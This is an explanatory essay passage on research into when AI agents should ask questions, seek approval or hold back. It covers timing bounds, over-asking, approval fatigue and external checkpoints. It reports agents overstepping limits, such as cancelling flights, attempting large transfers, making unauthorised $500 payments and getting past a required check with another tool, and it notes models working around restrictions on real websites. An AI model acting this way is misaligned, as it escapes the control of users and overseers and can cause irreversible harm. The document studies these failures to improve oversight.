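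Some agents failed because they did things in the wrong order. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the lack of money in the simulated account stopped them. When the problem appeared during a task, 74% of the agents that failed had seen it in a tool's output and carried on.

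These failures show a limit to Anthropic's advice about raising concerns before starting. In 37% of the pairs, the agent could discover the problem only by beginning the task. An agent can still take a smaller, reversible step first, such as looking up available flights before it cancels the old one. What it learns might change its decision, which is the idea behind quasi-option value.

The experiment is limited because software wrote the tasks, each model attempted each task only once, and another language model judged the answers. But three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them well designed.

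### How late is too late?

Suppose an agent spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report and then learns that the user meant financial quarters, not calendar ones. One question at the second step would have saved most of that work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on the value of an answer that arrives at time *t*:

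$$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t)\le \mathrm{VOI}_d(0)\,\big(1-C_d(t)\big)$$

Here *d* is the kind of missing information, VOI is the value of receiving it, and *C* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If 40% of the actions depended on the information, receiving it now can be worth at most 60% of what it would have been worth at the start. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo any of the actions that depended on it.

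To test the idea, Gulati and colleagues removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it later, at fixed points in the agent's work, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts. The first two rows come from a set of short tasks with software tools, and the last from a set of programming tasks:

| Missing information | Given from the start | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never given |
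|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool tasks) | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Which data to use (tool tasks) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| The goal (programming tasks) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal was very useful near the start and useless by the 70% mark. The value of being told which data to use fell more gradually, because an agent can to some extent find the right data itself.

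The figures in Gulati and colleagues' paper only partly support its conclusion that information arriving after the midpoint of a task is worse than none. In the programming tasks, even information that arrived after 90% of the work was much better than none. This may be partly because some of these tasks took only one step when the instructions were complete, so the "late" information also arrived at the first step. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, timing made little difference because the agents usually failed even with full instructions.

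The researchers then ran 300 sessions of office work in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively, which is late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, against 11% for Claude. Asking more often wasn't enough to make GPT-5.2 succeed, but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking made it worse.

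### When an agent asks too much

Telling an agent to ask whenever it notices an ambiguity creates other problems. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested this on GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had a definite meaning in mind. The user answered relevant questions, corrected wrong assumptions and otherwise told the model to use its best judgment. The three sets of tasks were general-knowledge questions, database queries and charts:

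| Task | Instruction to the model | Correct answers | Average turns | Wrong assumptions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | None | 63.5% | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| General knowledge | Ask if ambiguous | 59.8% | 4.2 | 0.28 |
| General knowledge | Refined instructions | 64.7% | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| Database queries | None | 66.2% | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| Database queries | Ask if ambiguous | 61.7% | 3.3 | 0.34 |
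| Database queries | Refined instructions | 68.7% | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| Charts | None | 69.5% | 1.8 | 1.16 |
| Charts | Ask if ambiguous | 70.1% | 2.3 | 0.73 |
| Charts | Refined instructions | 69.3% | 2.1 | 0.93 |

The simple instruction to ask questions reduced wrong assumptions everywhere but lengthened every kind of conversation. Accuracy dropped by about four percentage points on two of the three sets and rose slightly on the third. Many of the extra questions were useless because the model asked users to confirm what it had already worked out, asked about ever finer details of a settled point, or repeated an earlier question in different words.

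To write the refined instructions, Dutta and colleagues used an automated tool to look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. They counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, and gave irrelevant questions more weight when there was less left to find out. For example, when a request has four possible meanings and two points to settle, an irrelevant question counts as a quarter of a fault at the start, half a fault after the user has settled one point, and a whole fault after both. The refined instructions removed fewer wrong assumptions than the simple instruction did, but the conversations stayed short.

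Better instructions don't change the model itself. Developers can also train a model to ask, and one way to do so would be to reward each question by how much its answer is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty about what the user means:

$$\text{reward}(q)=H(M)-\sum_{r}P(r\mid q)\,H(M\mid r)$$

Here *q* is the question, *r* is a possible reply, *M* is the user's meaning, and *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a user who knows two Anns says "Send it to Ann." If the model considers both equally likely, asking which Ann the user means earns a reward of 1 bit. If the model is already 95% sure, the same question earns only about 0.3 bits, and asking again after the user has answered earns nothing. This kind of training would discourage the repeated questions that Dutta and colleagues observed.

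However, bits measure uncertainty, not importance. Asking which of eight equally likely names to give a file earns 3 bits. That is about ten times as much as checking which Ann is meant when the model is 95% sure, even if the message contains her colleague's medical records. The reward therefore also has to reflect how much the answer would improve the agent's action. Gulati and colleagues mention earlier work by Rao and Daumé, who ranked clarifying questions this way.

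Measuring uncertainty may also help little unless the model's estimates are good. Dutta and colleagues tried a method that sampled eight interpretations of each request and asked a question only if the interpretations differed enough. It hardly changed the number of wrong assumptions, which rose from 0.81 to 0.86 per conversation on the general-knowledge questions and fell slightly on the other two sets.

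### Approval fatigue

Asking for permission is different from asking what the user meant. An agent may understand a task perfectly and still need someone to approve a payment. If it asks for approval at every step, it may cause approval fatigue, where people who have seen hundreds of harmless requests start clicking "yes" without reading them.

Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, five of which could do lasting damage. If it asks about all 500 and the user reads one request in ten, the user will examine an average of 0.5 dangerous steps. If it asks about only 20 steps, the user may read every request. If those 20 include four of the dangerous steps, the user would then examine all four, but the agent would take the fifth without review.

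Asking less often therefore helps only if something reliably identifies the dangerous steps. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that agents shouldn't be left to identify them alone, since they were no more careful with actions that changed something than with actions that didn't. Tool labels like those proposed in *Can You Undo It?* would let ordinary software require approval for a deletion or a payment, regardless of the agent's judgment.

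The simulated users in these experiments could not show approval fatigue, since they answered the tenth question as carefully as the first. Asking therefore probably looks more useful in the results than it would be with busy people.

### Working around a restriction

Even an alert user can't block an action if the agent doesn't wait for permission. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Microsoft's draft rule forbids such workarounds.

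Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their simulations. Claude Opus 4.7 got past a required check by using a different tool, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorised $500 transfer after noting that the tool for verifying it was missing. These agents noticed the obstacles but treated them as problems to solve rather than reasons to stop, so being better at recognising ambiguity would not have helped.

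One remedy is to put the decision outside the agent. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that examines each action before it happens. If the instructions are incomplete, a necessary fact is unverified, or the agent lacks the authority to act, the checkpoint blocks the action and tells the agent to ask, check or hand over to a person. Like Carey's shutdown module, the checkpoint doesn't rely on the agent's judgment, but it can block only actions taken through routes its designers thought to cover.

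### Would more capable agents do better?

More capable agents are not reliably better at holding back. Within each model that Liu and colleagues tested, an agent that completed the first task in a pair was no more likely to hold back correctly in the second. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting than earlier versions but worse at holding back, while newer Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points, respectively. Models with publicly released weights were about as good at acting as the others, but they held back correctly 53% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. These differences suggest that restraint depends a good deal on how developers train a model. The study does not cover the stronger models that companies have released since.

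These findings show that an AI can recognize that it is uncertain and still act as if it were not. Anyone who wants a superintelligence to ask before acting, for the reasons given in *The Off-Switch Game*, would have to make sure that its actions depend on its uncertainty. The findings don't directly test the theory of value learning, though. A language model doesn't keep a list of candidate values and choose the action with the highest expected utility, as Dewey's agent does, so its failure to ask is no evidence that Dewey's agent would fail to ask.

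A superintelligence might also need to ask fewer questions, since it could work out from context which Ann or which column a user meant. The experiments are least informative about questions that people can't yet answer, because in the experiments where an agent could ask and get a reply, the researchers had already decided what the user wanted. An AI that asked whether to make a permanent change to human heredity would be asking people who had not yet decided.
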